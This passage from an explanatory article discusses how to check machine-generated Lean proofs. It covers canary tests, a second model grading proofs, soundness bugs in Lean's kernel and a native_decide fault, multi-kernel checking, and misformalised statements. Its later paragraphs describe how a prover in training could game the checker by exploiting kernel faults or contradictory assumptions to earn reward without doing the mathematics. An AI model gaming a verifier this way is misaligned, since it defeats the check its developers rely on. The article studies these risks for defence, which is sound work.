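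Canaries test the checker and do not detect misformalised statements. If a theorem has contradictory assumptions, it can be proved but its negation cannot, so the pair would look normal.

### A second model as reader

GasStationManager's other idea was to train a second model to read each accepted proof, without access to Lean, and estimate the probability that it is valid. The training would use a proper scoring rule, which gives the model its highest average score when it reports its actual estimate. Scoring requires some proofs whose validity is known by other means, and accepted proofs of canaries could provide the invalid ones.

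The trial with o3 and Claude Opus 4 informally tested this idea with models not trained for the task. Both flagged the `apply?` but also rejected a valid proof. Their explanations were less reliable than their verdict on the false proof. Thomas Zhu found that several errors o3 reported did not exist, including a supposedly missing conversion between number types that Lean provides. Opus 4 predicted that later steps in the same proof would fail, but Lean accepts them.

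In the valid proof, `mathd_numbertheory_221`, both models identified the main argument, that numbers with exactly three divisors are the squares of primes. But Opus 4 called the proof invalid, partly on the grounds that tactics such as `rfl` and `decide` would not finish the steps, although Lean had already confirmed that they do. It also objected to a mistaken comment in the code, which does not affect the proof because Lean ignores comments.

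GasStationManager tried a few more proofs from DeepSeek and Kimina and thought the models reading them generally followed them well. That is too few to give an error rate, and newer models would probably do better. DeepSeek's original archive had one false proof among 439, so a reader that wrongly rejected 5% of the valid ones would flag about 22 of them along with the false one. A person could check each flagged proof, but if the reader's verdicts set the reward, the model being trained would lose credit for valid proofs that are merely hard to read.

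### Faults in Lean itself

Comparator, a strict checker, should stop most of the exploits reported in released provers, but it relies on Lean's kernel, which has had soundness bugs of its own. In May 2025, Carneiro found one while developing lean4lean, an independent checker, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. People reported more soundness bugs in 2026, including one that made the kernel accept a deliberately fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

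A fault reported in September 2026 lay outside Lean's kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. This mismatch made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem with `native_decide`. An axiom check exposes the false proof because it lists the extra axiom that `native_decide` adds. The firm found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days.

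Nobody has reported any of these faults in the outputs of the released provers, but a training run against a strict checker would still reward a model for finding one. An AI system helped to find one in a code review, which makes it more plausible that a prover could do so. However, a prover in training finds faults by trial and error, and a fault deep in the kernel may be much harder to reach that way.

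Lean's developers have responded by adding more kernels to Comparator, which once used only the official one. Its `--paranoid` option now checks each proof with several independently written kernels, so a false proof has to exploit a fault in all of them. This takes longer. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares kernels, the fastest one listed takes about a minute to run the tests, and nanoda, one of the kernels that come with Lean, takes 16 minutes.

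Additional kernels do not catch misformalised statements. In Rute's thread on unsolved problems, Boris Alexeev called misformalisation the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. It could become more important in training as checkers improve. Once a developer has blocked the other exploits, contradictory assumptions in the training problems may be the easiest remaining way for a model to earn a reward without doing the intended mathematics.
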